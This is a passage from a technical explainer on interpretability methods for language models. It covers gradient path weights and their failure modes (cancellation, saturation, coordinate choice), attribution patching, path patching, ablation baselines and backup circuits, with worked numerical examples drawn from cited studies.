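Here m is the quantity of interest, and the gradient comes from a linear version of the model for the prompt x. RelP freezes the attention weights and the divisors in normalisation, as attribution graphs do. The neurons' nonlinear function, SiLU, multiplies a number z by a factor σ(z) between 0 and 1. RelP also freezes this factor, which turns the function into multiplication by a constant.

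Llama's feed-forward steps also multiply pairs of computed numbers, and RelP halves the gradient at these points. Suppose the two numbers are 3 and 4. The usual rule, value times gradient, gives each a contribution of 12, for a total of 24, but their product is only 12. With the gradient halved, each contributes 6, and the total is 12.

Arora and colleagues compared RelP with integrated gradients on subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used 300 pairs of prompts for each of four sentence types to choose neurons and 40 new pairs to test them. In the test, they set every neuron they had not chosen to its average value. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the correct verb that remains, where zero is the preference when every neuron is set to its average.

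With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and averaging just those neurons removed nearly all of the preference. Integrated gradients needed more neurons for the same result and ten backward passes instead of one. Circuits had to be about 100 times larger when the units were the outputs of the feed-forward steps instead of the hidden units. With hidden units and RelP, the circuits were about as small as those made of learned features. The attention heads stayed in place throughout, so the 200 neurons do not completely explain agreement.

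The researchers then tested the connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. About 100,000 edges, far too many to inspect one by one, were enough to reach over 80% faithfulness. The paper calls this 10% of the candidates, but it also gives a maximum of 500,000 candidates per example, which would make it at least 20%.

Edges that measured direct effects did better than edges that measured total effects. Total effects can count the same path twice. In the four-node graph, A's direct effect on the output is 0.3, and its total effect, which includes the path through B, is 0.7. If we put 0.7 on the edge from A to the output and also keep the path through B, the total for the input becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.24 = 0.66 instead of 0.42.

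In a case study, Arora and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful. These fell into six groups: Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital, and saying "Austin". Suppressing the Texas group led the model to name the capitals of other states. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for every group except states.

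Changing the activation of one neuron in the group for saying a capital could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of a set of 50 similar questions. This is good evidence that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital. The six-group circuit is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose its 23 neurons by hand and set a separate strength for each group.

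RelP's advantage over integrated gradients may also depend on the test. Arora and colleagues report that RelP was the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers several models and tasks. But in one comparison on the same benchmark, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports an average score of 0.26 for RelP and 0.47 for integrated gradients with ten steps, where higher is better. The result on agreement therefore doesn't show that RelP is the better choice in general.

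### Tracing a concept instead of a word

Researchers can now build attribution graphs without access to a company's private models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a free library for popular open-weight models, and Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use the graphs in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* to study what a model represents internally but may not express in its next word. For example, a model may recognise that a quotation is toxic but continue the sentence with the harmless word "removed". A graph for "removed" explains why the model chose that word, but not how it recognised the toxicity. They therefore trace the score of a linear probe, which measures how far the hidden state points in a direction associated with a concept such as toxicity.

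For each prompt, they made one graph for the probe's score and another for the predicted token. They then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two graphs. The table shows the average probe score and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the predicted token changed.

| Model and concept | Original | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
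| Gemma-2-2B, toxicity | 102.52 | 41.28 (0%) | 101.82 (100%) |
| Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness | 41.87 | 29.84 (25%) | 41.84 (100%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, toxicity | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, truthfulness | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) |

For toxicity, the two graphs clearly identified features with different effects. The results for truthfulness are weaker. Removing the probe-only features also changed a quarter of the predicted tokens in Gemma, and had no measurable effect on the probe's score in Llama.

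Palit and colleagues conclude that the model uses separable mechanisms to recognise a concept and to choose a word, but the features that appear in both graphs complicate this conclusion. Removing these shared features lowered Gemma's toxicity score to 36.50, slightly further than removing the probe-only features did, and changed the predicted token on 38% of prompts.

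## When does the largest product of gradients mislead?

A path can have the largest weight in a gradient graph even when the output barely depends on the path's starting point. Du and colleagues warn that researchers can misread gradient paths if they have wrong expectations or overlook confounding factors. The BERT experiments showed a bias towards skip connections. Path weights can also mislead because strong paths can cancel each other out, and because the weights depend on how we draw the graph and choose a vector's coordinates. In addition, a derivative describes only small changes and can almost vanish at a component that matters.

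### A strong path and a zero gradient

In the earlier example f(x, y) = e^x + (x − y)y, the two paths from y cancel at x = 2 and y = 1. A search for the most positive path returns the direct path, with weight 1, but the path through the subtraction has weight −1, so the gradient with respect to y is zero. Raising y by 0.1 changes the output by only −0.01.

The top path's weight correctly describes one of the two ways y affects the output. If we raise y by 0.1 where it enters the product as a factor, but keep the old y in the subtraction, the product rises from 1 to 1.1, which matches the path's weight of 1. If we raise y only in the subtraction, the product falls to 0.9. Changing y itself does both at once, so the product becomes 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. We therefore can't conclude from the top path that the output is sensitive to y.

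A simple safeguard is to report the gradient beside the top path. Dividing the gradient's absolute value by Z, the sum of the absolute path weights, gives the fraction that remains after cancellation. This fraction is 0/2 = 0 here and 3/5 = 0.6 at x = 5 and y = 1. A value near zero is a warning that other paths offset the top one. Calculating the fraction takes two backward sweeps.

Cancellation also causes errors in methods that add up all the paths. Attribution patching, for example, works like edge attribution patching but scores components instead of connections. It estimates the scores for all components with two forward passes and one backward pass, while replacing the values takes a separate run for each component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons in the language model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per token.

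Kramár and colleagues therefore use the estimates to decide which components to test first, then test the most promising ones by replacing them. These tests reveal when an estimate was too high. But if an estimate is far too low, the researcher may never test that component. Cancellation is one cause of such underestimates.

A component can affect the output directly, along the skip connections, and indirectly, through later layers. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, a hundredth of the true value.

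The remedy, GradDrop, runs one backward pass for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the hidden state. Each pass adds up only the paths that go around the blocked layer. GradDrop averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates and multiplies the average by L/(L − 1), where L is the number of layers, because the pass that blocks the component's own layer always gives zero.

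For example, a component in the first of three layers might have a direct effect of 1 and an effect of −1 through the second layer. The ordinary estimate is then zero. Blocking each layer in turn gives 0, 1 and 0, so the GradDrop score is (1/3) × (3/2) = 0.5. The component now ranks high enough for a real test, although the test may show that its effects do cancel.

To check whether cancellation explained the misses, Kramár and colleagues divided the direct effects of components by their total effects. A ratio far above 1 means indirect effects cancel most of the direct one. They highlighted three feed-forward neurons whose estimates GradDrop greatly improved. Two had ratios of 5.35 and 12.2, compared with a median of 0.77 for components with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation could explain its miss only if two indirect effects offset each other.

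Averaging over prompts can also cancel effects, because a component may raise the quantity of interest on one prompt and lower it on another. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value for each pair of prompts before averaging. Lu and colleagues' path influence averages signed weights, so a path with weight 5 on one input and −5 on another would have an influence of zero.

### Splitting one operation into several

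Dividing the softmax into steps can change the top path, as it did in the earlier two-token attention head. The effect is much larger when one token gets almost all the attention. For example, if a head has a weight of 0.99 on the first of two tokens, values of 1 and 0, and a query of 2, the derivative of its output through the first token's key is 0.99 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.0198. If the graph splits the softmax into exponentials and a normalising sum, the same derivative becomes the sum of two much larger path weights with opposite signs.

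| Path from the first token | Softmax as one operation | Softmax in separate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Through the value | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Through the key, straight to the attention weight | 0.0198 | 1.98 |
| Through the key and the normalising sum | – | −1.96 |
| Total through the key | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |

The path through the value is 50 times as strong as the path through the key when softmax is treated as one operation, but half as strong when softmax is split into separate steps.

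In this example, splitting the softmax multiplies the strongest path through the key by 1/(1 − a), where a is the attention weight. That is a factor of 2 when attention is evenly divided between two tokens, as in the earlier example, and 100 when a is 0.99. The distortion is therefore greatest when a is near 1, where a small change in the key has very little effect.

mygrad, a Python library for automatic differentiation, defines softmax as a single operation, while the comments in the code of dfdx, a Rust library, write it out as a series of subtractions, exponentials, sums and logarithms. As a standard precaution against overflow, the series subtracts the largest score before taking exponentials and later adds it back. If we draw every step as a node, the first key gains three more paths to the output through the largest score, with weights of 1.96, 0.02 and −1.98, which add up to zero.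 Two of these paths are each about as strong as the strongest path in the graph, even though the precaution only keeps numbers within the computer's range.

Du and colleagues build their graphs from primitive operations such as addition, multiplication and exponentials, but they don't say how they represent softmax. We would need to know this to interpret the 76% of path weight they found in the keys of BERT's last layer. Even for simple functions, the number of paths can depend on the representation. In the instructions for brunoflow, the library they released, x² is a single power operation with one path, whereas x · x would have two.

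The best reply is to merge steps that have no separate meaning for the question. Few researchers would want to know whether influence went through the normalising sum of a softmax, so it makes sense to treat the whole softmax as one node. An influence pattern depends even less on how we draw the graph, because it uses the total derivative between its chosen nodes, which stays the same however we draw the steps in between. Someone still has to choose those nodes.

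Merging is useful only up to a point. A graph with a single arrow from the input to the output has no ambiguous paths, but the weight of its only path is just the gradient of the output with respect to the input. A claim about a strongest path is more convincing if it holds in at least two reasonable graphs of the same network.

### Rotating the coordinates

Even with a fixed set of operations, path weights depend on the coordinates of each vector. Suppose an input x feeds a hidden vector (h₁, h₂) = (x, 0), and the output is h₁. There is one path with a non-zero weight, x → h₁ → output, and its weight is 1. Now we rotate the hidden vector by 45 degrees and adjust the learned weights on both sides to match:

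h₁′ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2 and h₂′ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, with output = (h₁′ + h₂′)/√2.

The output still equals x, but there are now two paths, each with weight (1/√2) × (1/√2) = 0.5. In a vector of 512 numbers, a suitable rotation could spread the same influence over 512 paths, each with weight 1/512.

Coordinate changes that also skew the axes can distort path weights even more. If h₁′ = h₁ + 10h₂ and h₂′ = h₁ + 11h₂, the output is 11h₁′ − 10h₂′, which again equals h₁. The path from x with weight 1 has been replaced by two paths with weights 11 and −10, which nearly cancel.

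This freedom exists in real Transformers. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, so it doesn't change if we rotate both vectors in the same way after the model computes them. We can also rotate a head's value vectors and undo the rotation in the matrix that produces the head's output. But rotating the neurons in a feed-forward step before the nonlinear function would change what the network computes, because that function acts on each neuron separately.

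The choice of basis for the value vector can also change which branch of a layer the top path takes. Suppose a head gives a token an attention weight of 1 and passes one number through a single entry of the value vector. If this path has a total weight of 1.2, it is stronger than the skip connection, which has weight 1. Rotating the value vector by 45 degrees splits the path into two, each with weight 0.6. The top path then goes through the skip connection, even though the model still computes the same function.

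One way to avoid the problem is to measure something that rotation doesn't change, such as the total through a whole vector or the norm of its matrix of derivatives. But an exact search for the strongest path no longer works on whole vectors, and norms give only an upper bound. Another way is to choose meaningful coordinates first, as attribution graphs do with learned features. The path weights then depend on how the researcher trained those features, but that choice is at least explicit.

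### Saturated attention

The derivative through a key can be close to zero even when the key has a large effect. In the two-token head, it is 2a(1 − a), where a is the first token's attention weight. As a approaches 1, less attention remains on the second token to move to the first, so a slightly better match makes almost no difference. The derivative is 0.5 when a is 0.5, 0.18 when a is 0.9 and about 0.02 when a is 0.99.

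The derivative can greatly underestimate the effect of a large change. Suppose we lower the first key by 2.3, which makes the two scores equal and reduces a from 0.99 to 0.5. The head's output falls by 0.49. Multiplying the change in the key by the derivative at the original key predicts a fall of only 0.05, less than a tenth of the true effect.

| Estimate of the change in output | Result |
|---|---|
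| Derivative at the original key | −0.05 |
| Average derivative at 5 points between the two keys | −0.38 |
| Average derivative at 50 points | −0.48 |
| Recomputed attention weights | −0.49 |
| Actual change | −0.49 |

The averages follow the formula for the integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching, with the points spaced evenly from the replacement key to the original. They work because attention is still changing at some of these points, so the choice of comparison input matters. If the second prompt also gave the first token an attention weight close to 1, every point in between would be in the flat region, though the effect would then be small.

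For each query or key, Kramár and colleagues instead substitute its version from the second prompt and recompute the attention weights. They then multiply the change in each weight by the gradient with respect to that weight and add the products. In the example, the first weight falls by 0.49 and the second rises by 0.49. The gradients equal the two values, 1 and 0, so the estimate is −0.49 × 1 + 0.49 × 0 = −0.49.

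The correction computes the softmax exactly and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On one set of prompts in the language model Pythia-12B, ordinary attribution patching badly underestimated the effects of many components, especially queries and keys. Many of these had a large effect on attention weights, which fits the explanation. Recomputing attention accounted for most of the improvement on these prompts, and GradDrop added less.

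The correction applies only to the queries and keys themselves. If an earlier neuron acts by changing a key, the estimate of its effect still uses a gradient that has passed through the saturated softmax. Averaging can help with these neurons because it also evaluates the later steps at intermediate values.

The quantity of interest can also cause saturation. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a variant of edge attribution patching that uses KL divergence to measure how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those on the clean prompt. KL divergence is zero on the clean prompt and positive whenever the predictions differ, so the clean prompt is a minimum, where the gradient with respect to every score is exactly zero. A single gradient taken there would give every path a weight of zero, so the variant has to average over other inputs.

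### Small changes and removals

Saturation is an extreme case of a general limit. Du and colleagues describe the gradient as the best linear approximation to the network near one input:

f(y + εv) ≈ f(y) + ε(∇f · v),

where v is the direction of the change and ε is its size. The error becomes negligible compared with ε as ε approaches zero, but the formula gives no such assurance for a large change. They acknowledge that this locality is a common criticism of gradient-based methods. Removing a component is usually a large change, so its effect can differ from a gradient-based estimate in size or even in sign.

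In f at x = 2 and y = 1, the gradient with respect to y is zero, but setting y to 0 lowers the output by 1. The path weights exactly predict the effect of changing y in one place at a time: the output falls from 1 to 0 if we set y to 0 only where it is a factor, and rises from 1 to 2 if we set it to 0 only in the subtraction. Their sum predicts that removing y from both places has no effect, but the output is then 2 × 0 = 0, a fall of 1. The two paths meet in a multiplication, so the effect of one depends on the value of the other, and no sum of separate path effects can include this interaction.

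A derivative can also greatly overestimate the effect of a change. Suppose a head divides its attention evenly between two tokens with values of 1 and 0, and the query is 20. The derivative through the first key is 0.5 × 0.5 × 20 = 5, so raising the key by 1 should raise the output by 5. The actual increase is 0.5, because the attention weight can't exceed 1. A search for the strongest path would favour this key, although no change to it could raise or lower the output by more than 0.5.

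Multiplying a path weight by the actual change at its source, as attribution methods do, puts the estimate on the right scale. But it doesn't correct for curvature, which is another reason Kramár and colleagues use the estimates only as a shortlist for real tests. Attribution patching found the most important components with less compute than any other method they compared, and AtP\*, the version with both repairs, improved on it. GradDrop requires noticeable extra compute at the outset because it needs a backward pass for every layer.

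To estimate what the shortlist leaves out, they replace the values of random groups of the remaining components. If this has little effect, the estimates probably didn't miss a component with a large effect. This gives a statistical bound on how large an effect a missed component could have, which a path search based on gradients alone can't provide.

### Do gradients agree across different wordings?

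A derivative describes only the effect of small changes around one prompt, so a strong path might depend on how someone phrased the input. Zhang and colleagues measured how much gradients vary with wording. For each of 12 tasks, they took 100 examples, wrote or generated five paraphrases of each, and calculated gradients in GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M.

These are gradients with respect to the models' learned weights, not path products, but they are computed from path products. The gradient for a learned weight is the number that enters it multiplied by the sum of the products along all paths from there to the output, added up over the tokens. If its sign changes between paraphrases, the incoming number or the sum over later paths must have changed.

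The study uses two measures. The noise ratio divides the average distance between gradients for paraphrases of one example by the average distance between gradients for different examples, so lower is better. Sign consistency, calculated separately for each learned weight, is 1 if the gradient has the same sign for all five paraphrases, 0.6 if one differs and 0.2 if two differ. Random signs would give an average of 0.375. The table shows some of the results for GPT-2 small.

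| Task | Noise ratio | Sign consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, "is" or "are" | 0.13 | 0.76 |
| Agreement, sentences from the BLiMP test set | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Countries and capitals | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Colours of objects | 0.81 | 0.54 |

Paraphrases share some of their gradient, but many entries are unstable. In the name task, only 20% of the learned weights had a sign consistency of at least 0.7. The two agreement tasks also differ considerably, so a gradient that is stable on simple sentences about "is" and "are" may be less stable on other tests of the same rule. In Pythia-160M, about 80% of the learned weights had a sign consistency close to 0.38, which is about what random signs would give.

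Zhang and colleagues use the shared part of the gradient to rank attention heads. Their method, spectral circuit analysis, averages the gradients over paraphrases and groups each layer's components by type. Within each group, it finds the few directions that account for 95% of the variation in the gradients. It then scores each component by its share of those directions and by how well the group's gradients agree across examples. Rotating the value vectors inside a head doesn't change its score, so the method avoids that dependence on coordinates.

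They tested the rankings by replacing the outputs of the top-ranked heads with those from a corrupt prompt. The fewer heads they had to replace to remove the model's preference for the right answer, the better the ranking. On most tasks in GPT-2 small, spectral circuit analysis performed about as well as edge attribution patching, without needing corrupt prompts to choose the heads. But on three tasks, it needed 20 to 40 heads to remove about 80% of the preference, while the integrated-gradients version of edge attribution patching needed 5 to 15.

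Ranking heads by the size of the same gradients was generally less effective than either method. Ranking them by how consistently their gradients pointed in one direction across examples was often no better than a random order. So a head's gradients can be very consistent even when the head doesn't matter for the task.

On the name task, the ten heads that spectral circuit analysis ranked highest were all among the 26 that earlier researchers had identified by experiment. But across the whole ranking, its average precision was 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for edge attribution patching. It missed some heads that act earlier in the computation and detect repeated words. In Pythia-160M, it also scored lower on three tasks about gender and professions, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the noisier gradients.

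These results support averaging over paraphrases before tracing a path, since random variation shrinks with the square root of the number of paraphrases. They are weaker evidence about whether whole circuits are stable, because the noise ratio and sign consistency compare gradients, and two noisy gradients could still lead to the same list of heads. Both models are also tiny by current standards, and Zhang and colleagues list larger models as the next step.

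### What coarser nodes, absolute weights and averaging repair

None of the three common adjustments to a path search deals with all of these problems.

| Problem | Coarser nodes | Absolute weights | Averaging over inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Only inside a merged node | No | Sometimes |
| Level of detail | Only inside a merged node | No | No |
| Coordinates | Yes, if nodes are whole vectors | No | No |
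| Saturation | No | No | Mostly, with a suitable baseline |
| Locality | No | No | Partly |

Absolute weights help the least. They let a simple backward sweep handle negative derivatives, and taking absolute values before averaging stops effects on different prompts from cancelling. But they also hide whether two paths reinforce or cancel each other.

Averaging helps in f at x = 2. As y goes from 0 to 1, the two path weights average 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 1, the true change in the output. At the end point they added up to zero. In the saturated attention head with separate softmax steps, averaging between the two keys raises the total through the first key from 0.02 to 0.21. But the two paths in that total average 1.70 and −1.49, while the path through the value averages 0.85, so the top path still goes through the key, for the same artificial reason as before.

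Merging the softmax into one node removes those two paths but not the saturation, because 0.0198 is the correct derivative at the original key. Combining the two repairs gives a path weight of 0.21 through the key, which is a fair average of its effect over that range. The combination still can't predict the effect of removing a component when the rest of the network computes something different in response.

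## How can one test whether a model relies on a path?

To find out what a model does without a path, a researcher has to change the values on that path and run the model again. This kind of experiment can show that a path is sufficient or necessary for a behaviour. The path is sufficient if the behaviour remains when only that path keeps its normal values, and necessary if the behaviour disappears when only that path's values are changed.

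Suppose an output depends on two paths, p and q. Each has the value 1 normally and 0 when we neutralise it.

| Output | Only p kept | Only p neutralised | Verdict on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | sufficient and necessary |
| max(p, q) | 1 | 1 | sufficient, not necessary |
| min(p, q) | 0 | 0 | necessary, not sufficient |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the last two cases as "or" and "and" gates. They test necessity by putting values from a corrupt prompt into a run on the clean prompt (noising), and sufficiency by putting values from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupt one (denoising). If a researcher tests one route at a time, noising finds both inputs of an "and" gate but neither input of an "or" gate, while denoising does the opposite. The LSTM study tested its primary path for both necessity and sufficiency, but the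 BERT study's main test, which kept the patterns and neutralised the rest, tested only sufficiency.

Denoising a component can also make a path look shorter than it is. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination of the two words. Restoring the neuron's clean value restores the answer even if the head still has its corrupt value, because the clean value already includes the head's contribution. To test the whole path, we have to restore it from the input onwards.

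### Changing one path at a time

Path patching changes a single path and leaves the others alone. Kevin Wang and colleagues introduced a simple form of it in 2022, and Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended it to any set of paths. It uses a reference input, whose output we want to explain, and a counterfactual input, which supplies the replacement values:

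1. Run the model on both inputs and store the values.
2. Recompute the first node on the path, using the counterfactual value for the input that arrives along the path and reference values for its other inputs.
3. Pass the result only to the next node on the path. Every other node that reads it still gets the reference value.
4. Continue in this way to the output, and compare it with the original output.

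Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a network of two steps, f₀ and f₁, each with a skip connection. The first step gives A = x + f₀(x), and the output is A + f₁(A). For example, suppose f₀(x) = 2x and f₁(A) = A², with a reference input of 1 and a counterfactual input of 0. On the reference input, A is 3 and the output is 3 + 9 = 12.

Four paths lead from x to the output, because a path can go through or around each of the two steps. To patch the path through both steps, we recompute f₀ as 0 and pass this value only to f₁. The input to f₁ is then 0 plus the reference value 1 from the first skip connection, so f₁ returns 1² = 1 instead of 9. The second skip connection still supplies A = 3, so the output falls by 8, to 4. The path weight is 2 × 6 = 12, so the gradient predicts a fall of 12.

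Ablating the nodes on the path does more damage because it also cuts other paths. If we replace the outputs of f₀ and f₁ everywhere with their counterfactual values, both 0, the output falls from 12 to 1. This also cuts the path that goes through f₀ and around f₁, and the one that goes around f₀ and through f₁. In larger networks, node ablation can cut many more paths. In the earlier graph with 24 steps and about 16.8 million paths, ablating the steps on a path that uses only three of them would cut about 14.7 million paths.

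To define the method for any set of paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy each shared node until every path has its own copy of the input:

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

Changing only x₃ to 0 gives the result above. For the sufficiency test, we leave x₃ at 1 and set the other three copies to 0, which gives an output of 4. Keeping only this path therefore preserves a third of the output, while removing it reduces the output by two thirds. These fractions differ because f₁ squares the sum of the two paths into it, which makes them interact.

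Path patching can also separate a component's direct effect on the output from its effect through later components. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used it on sentences in which a war starts in a given year and the model must supply a later end year. Patching the direct path from a late feed-forward step to the output shows what that step contributes by itself, because the components after it still receive the original value.

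Many researchers now use the term for changing a single connection, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) does in its review of the field. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to approximate this test, which also combines all the paths through that connection. An automatic method called ACDC applies the test to one connection after another, working backwards from the output, and drops connections whose effect is below a threshold.

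### An explanation that needed more paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a well-known explanation of how language models repeat text, such as predicting "athan" after "N" when "Nathan" has already appeared. In this explanation, one attention head records at each token which token came before it. An "induction head" in a later layer then attends to a token whose predecessor matches the current one, and copies it.

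One experiment tested an explanation of two induction heads in a small two-layer model by keeping only the paths into the heads that the explanation requires and running random text through the other paths. The score compares the resulting change in the model's loss with the change from cutting every path through the two heads. A score of 100% means the loss stays the same on every example, and 0% means the explanation does no better than cutting every path through the heads.

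| Paths kept | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The original explanation | 28.2% |
| Also paths through other first-layer heads from the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Also paths from a few earlier tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths for repeating words regardless of what came before them | 73.5% |

The original explanation correctly identified a path the model uses, but that path alone accounted for just over a quarter of the behaviour. Most of the improvement came from paths that a search for only the strongest path would have missed.

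Even a score of 100% would show only that the paths in an explanation are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among five identical voters. Any three determine the result, so an explanation that names only three voters would score 100%, even though the other two also voted.

### What to put in the path's place

Neutralising a path means replacing its value with another, and the result of the test can depend on which value is used. Suppose a component has the value 6 after a plural subject and 4 after a singular one, and the model's preference for the plural verb is this value minus 5. The preference after a plural subject is then 1. It falls to 0 if the component's value is replaced with its average, 5, to −1 if it is replaced with the value from a singular sentence, and to −5 if it is replaced with zero.

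Setting the component to zero here gives the model a far stronger singular signal than any real sentence would, instead of removing the information about number. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all such replacements on one scale, where a dose of 1 is the component's normal value, 0 is the midpoint between two opposite prompts and −1 is its value on the opposite prompt. Setting the component to zero is a dose of −5 for plural subjects and +5 for singular ones. It would ruin the model's predictions for plural subjects and make the model more confident for singular ones. Lu and colleagues suspected a distortion of this kind in the LSTM ablations.

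*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing a component's output can damage a model's predictions. Deletion removes the component's information about the input, and spoofing introduces misleading information. Li and Janson try to minimise spoofing by replacing each component's output with a constant trained to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. The constant can't carry information about the particular input, so any extra damage from another input-independent replacement must come from spoofing.

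They compared the methods on attention heads and feed-forward steps in GPT-2 small, where the task was to complete a sentence with the right name. The table gives the damage for the median component relative to the trained constant. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the one from a matched prompt, which has the same wording but different names.

| Replacement value | Relative damage | Rank correlation with matched prompt |
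|---|---|---|
| Zero | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| Value from a random prompt | 5.6 | 0.83 |
| Average over prompts | 3.0 | 0.83 |
| Value from a matched prompt | 1.1 | 1 |
| Trained constant | 1 | 0.91 |

The choice of replacement values also affects tests of sufficiency. Li and Janson searched for the best set of 1,000 connections to keep with each type of replacement. With trained constants, the loss was 32% lower than with values from matched prompts, 62% lower than with averages and 88% lower than with values from random prompts. The choice also changed their view of a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand. With trained constants, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the handmade one, whereas with the other replacements, circuits smaller than the handmade one had losses 84% to 85% lower.

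Trained constants are a cautious choice for a necessity test, because they are trained to preserve the model's performance as well as possible without the component. In a sufficiency test, they make it easier for the proposed circuit to pass. The researcher trains constants for everything outside the circuit so that the circuit reproduces the model's predictions on the task, and some of the circuit's success could come from that training.

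Using values from another prompt tests only the effect of what differs between the two prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-" to GPT-2 small, which predicted another number with 88.1% probability. Adding noise to the input of one attention head reduced this to 82.5%, while giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognise that the prompt contains a number. Swapping one number for another can't reveal this, because both prompts contain a number.

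### When another route takes over

Suppose the output is max(p, q), with p = 1.1 and q = 1.0. A small change in p changes the output by the same amount, while a small change in q has no effect. The whole gradient runs through p, so the top gradient path does too. Yet if we set p to zero, the output only falls from 1.1 to 1.0. The top gradient path does determine the output in this run, but the model barely relies on it.

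Averaging gradients helps with locality but doesn't always solve this problem. If p rises from 0 to 1.1 while q stays at 1.0, the derivative with respect to p is zero until p passes q. The averaged attribution is then 0.1, which is how much the output falls when p is removed. If both rise together from zero, as in integrated gradients with a zero baseline, p is larger throughout and its attribution is the full 1.1.

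Real models also have backup routes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the name task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads play a large part in writing the correct name. The model normally scores that name 2.57 higher than the competing name. Removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main and backup heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

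Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. Both can have the same activation and the same derivative, and removing either one alone may have no effect. To tell them apart, their method removes the main components, then measures how much more each remaining component matters. In the example, removing q has no effect at first but has an effect of 1.0 once p is gone, while removing a component with no connection to the output has no effect in either case.

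In GPT-2 small, this ranking placed a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time. The best ranking from the intact model, which used attribution patching with GradDrop, did so 67% of the time. But the method requires knowing the main components in advance. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that components which seem to compensate for an ablation are often already active before it. They gradually weakened a main signal in four language models that judged statements true or false. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of those 68, 52 worked against the signal and opposed it less as it weakened, which would explain the apparent repair. They had selected components whose learned weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the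 proportions may not hold for other components.

A brake that is already active can appear in the gradient graph as a path with negative weight. But a dormant backup such as q has a path weight of zero, so no ranking of path weights at that input can reveal it.

### Several routes to the same fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched directly for alternative paths. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". A path here is a series of whole layers that process the name. Each layer contains many paths through the computation graph, so these paths are much coarser than those in a gradient search.

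The method first finds the layer at which the model can stop processing the name. It copies the name's hidden state from one layer into all later layers, and finds the earliest layer for which the model still outputs "German". It then searches for layers to skip. Skipped layers receive the hidden states from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English", while each layer on the path passes its output directly to the next layer on the path. The search starts from the name's initial vector and always makes the longest jump that keeps the output "German".

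In the paper's illustration, a jump from the start to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but a jump from the start to layer 4 works. The next jump, to layer 8, also works, and processing can stop after layer 9. To find an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeat the search and let it end at any layer. The table gives averages, with layers numbered from zero and the initial vector counted in the path length.

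| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Last layer of first path | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Prompts with a different alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

For about a third of the prompts, the start of one path also worked with the end of the other. The models can therefore reach the same answer through different series of layers, so blocking one series wouldn't always prevent the answer.

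The evidence for skipped layers is weaker in Llama, where about two thirds of the first paths used every layer up to their end. The final state was also often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues supplied that state to all later layers but gave the earlier layers the wrong person's values, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56.05%. Information about the name evidently also reached other tokens at intermediate layers.

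The greedy search probably missed some routes, so the true number could be higher. But Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the models use the deeper routes when nobody intervenes. The wrong person's values also affected where those routes ended. When the skipped layers received the path's own latest state instead, the average last layer of Llama's alternative paths rose from 13.93 to 17.73, although their length hardly changed.

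### What a convincing report contains

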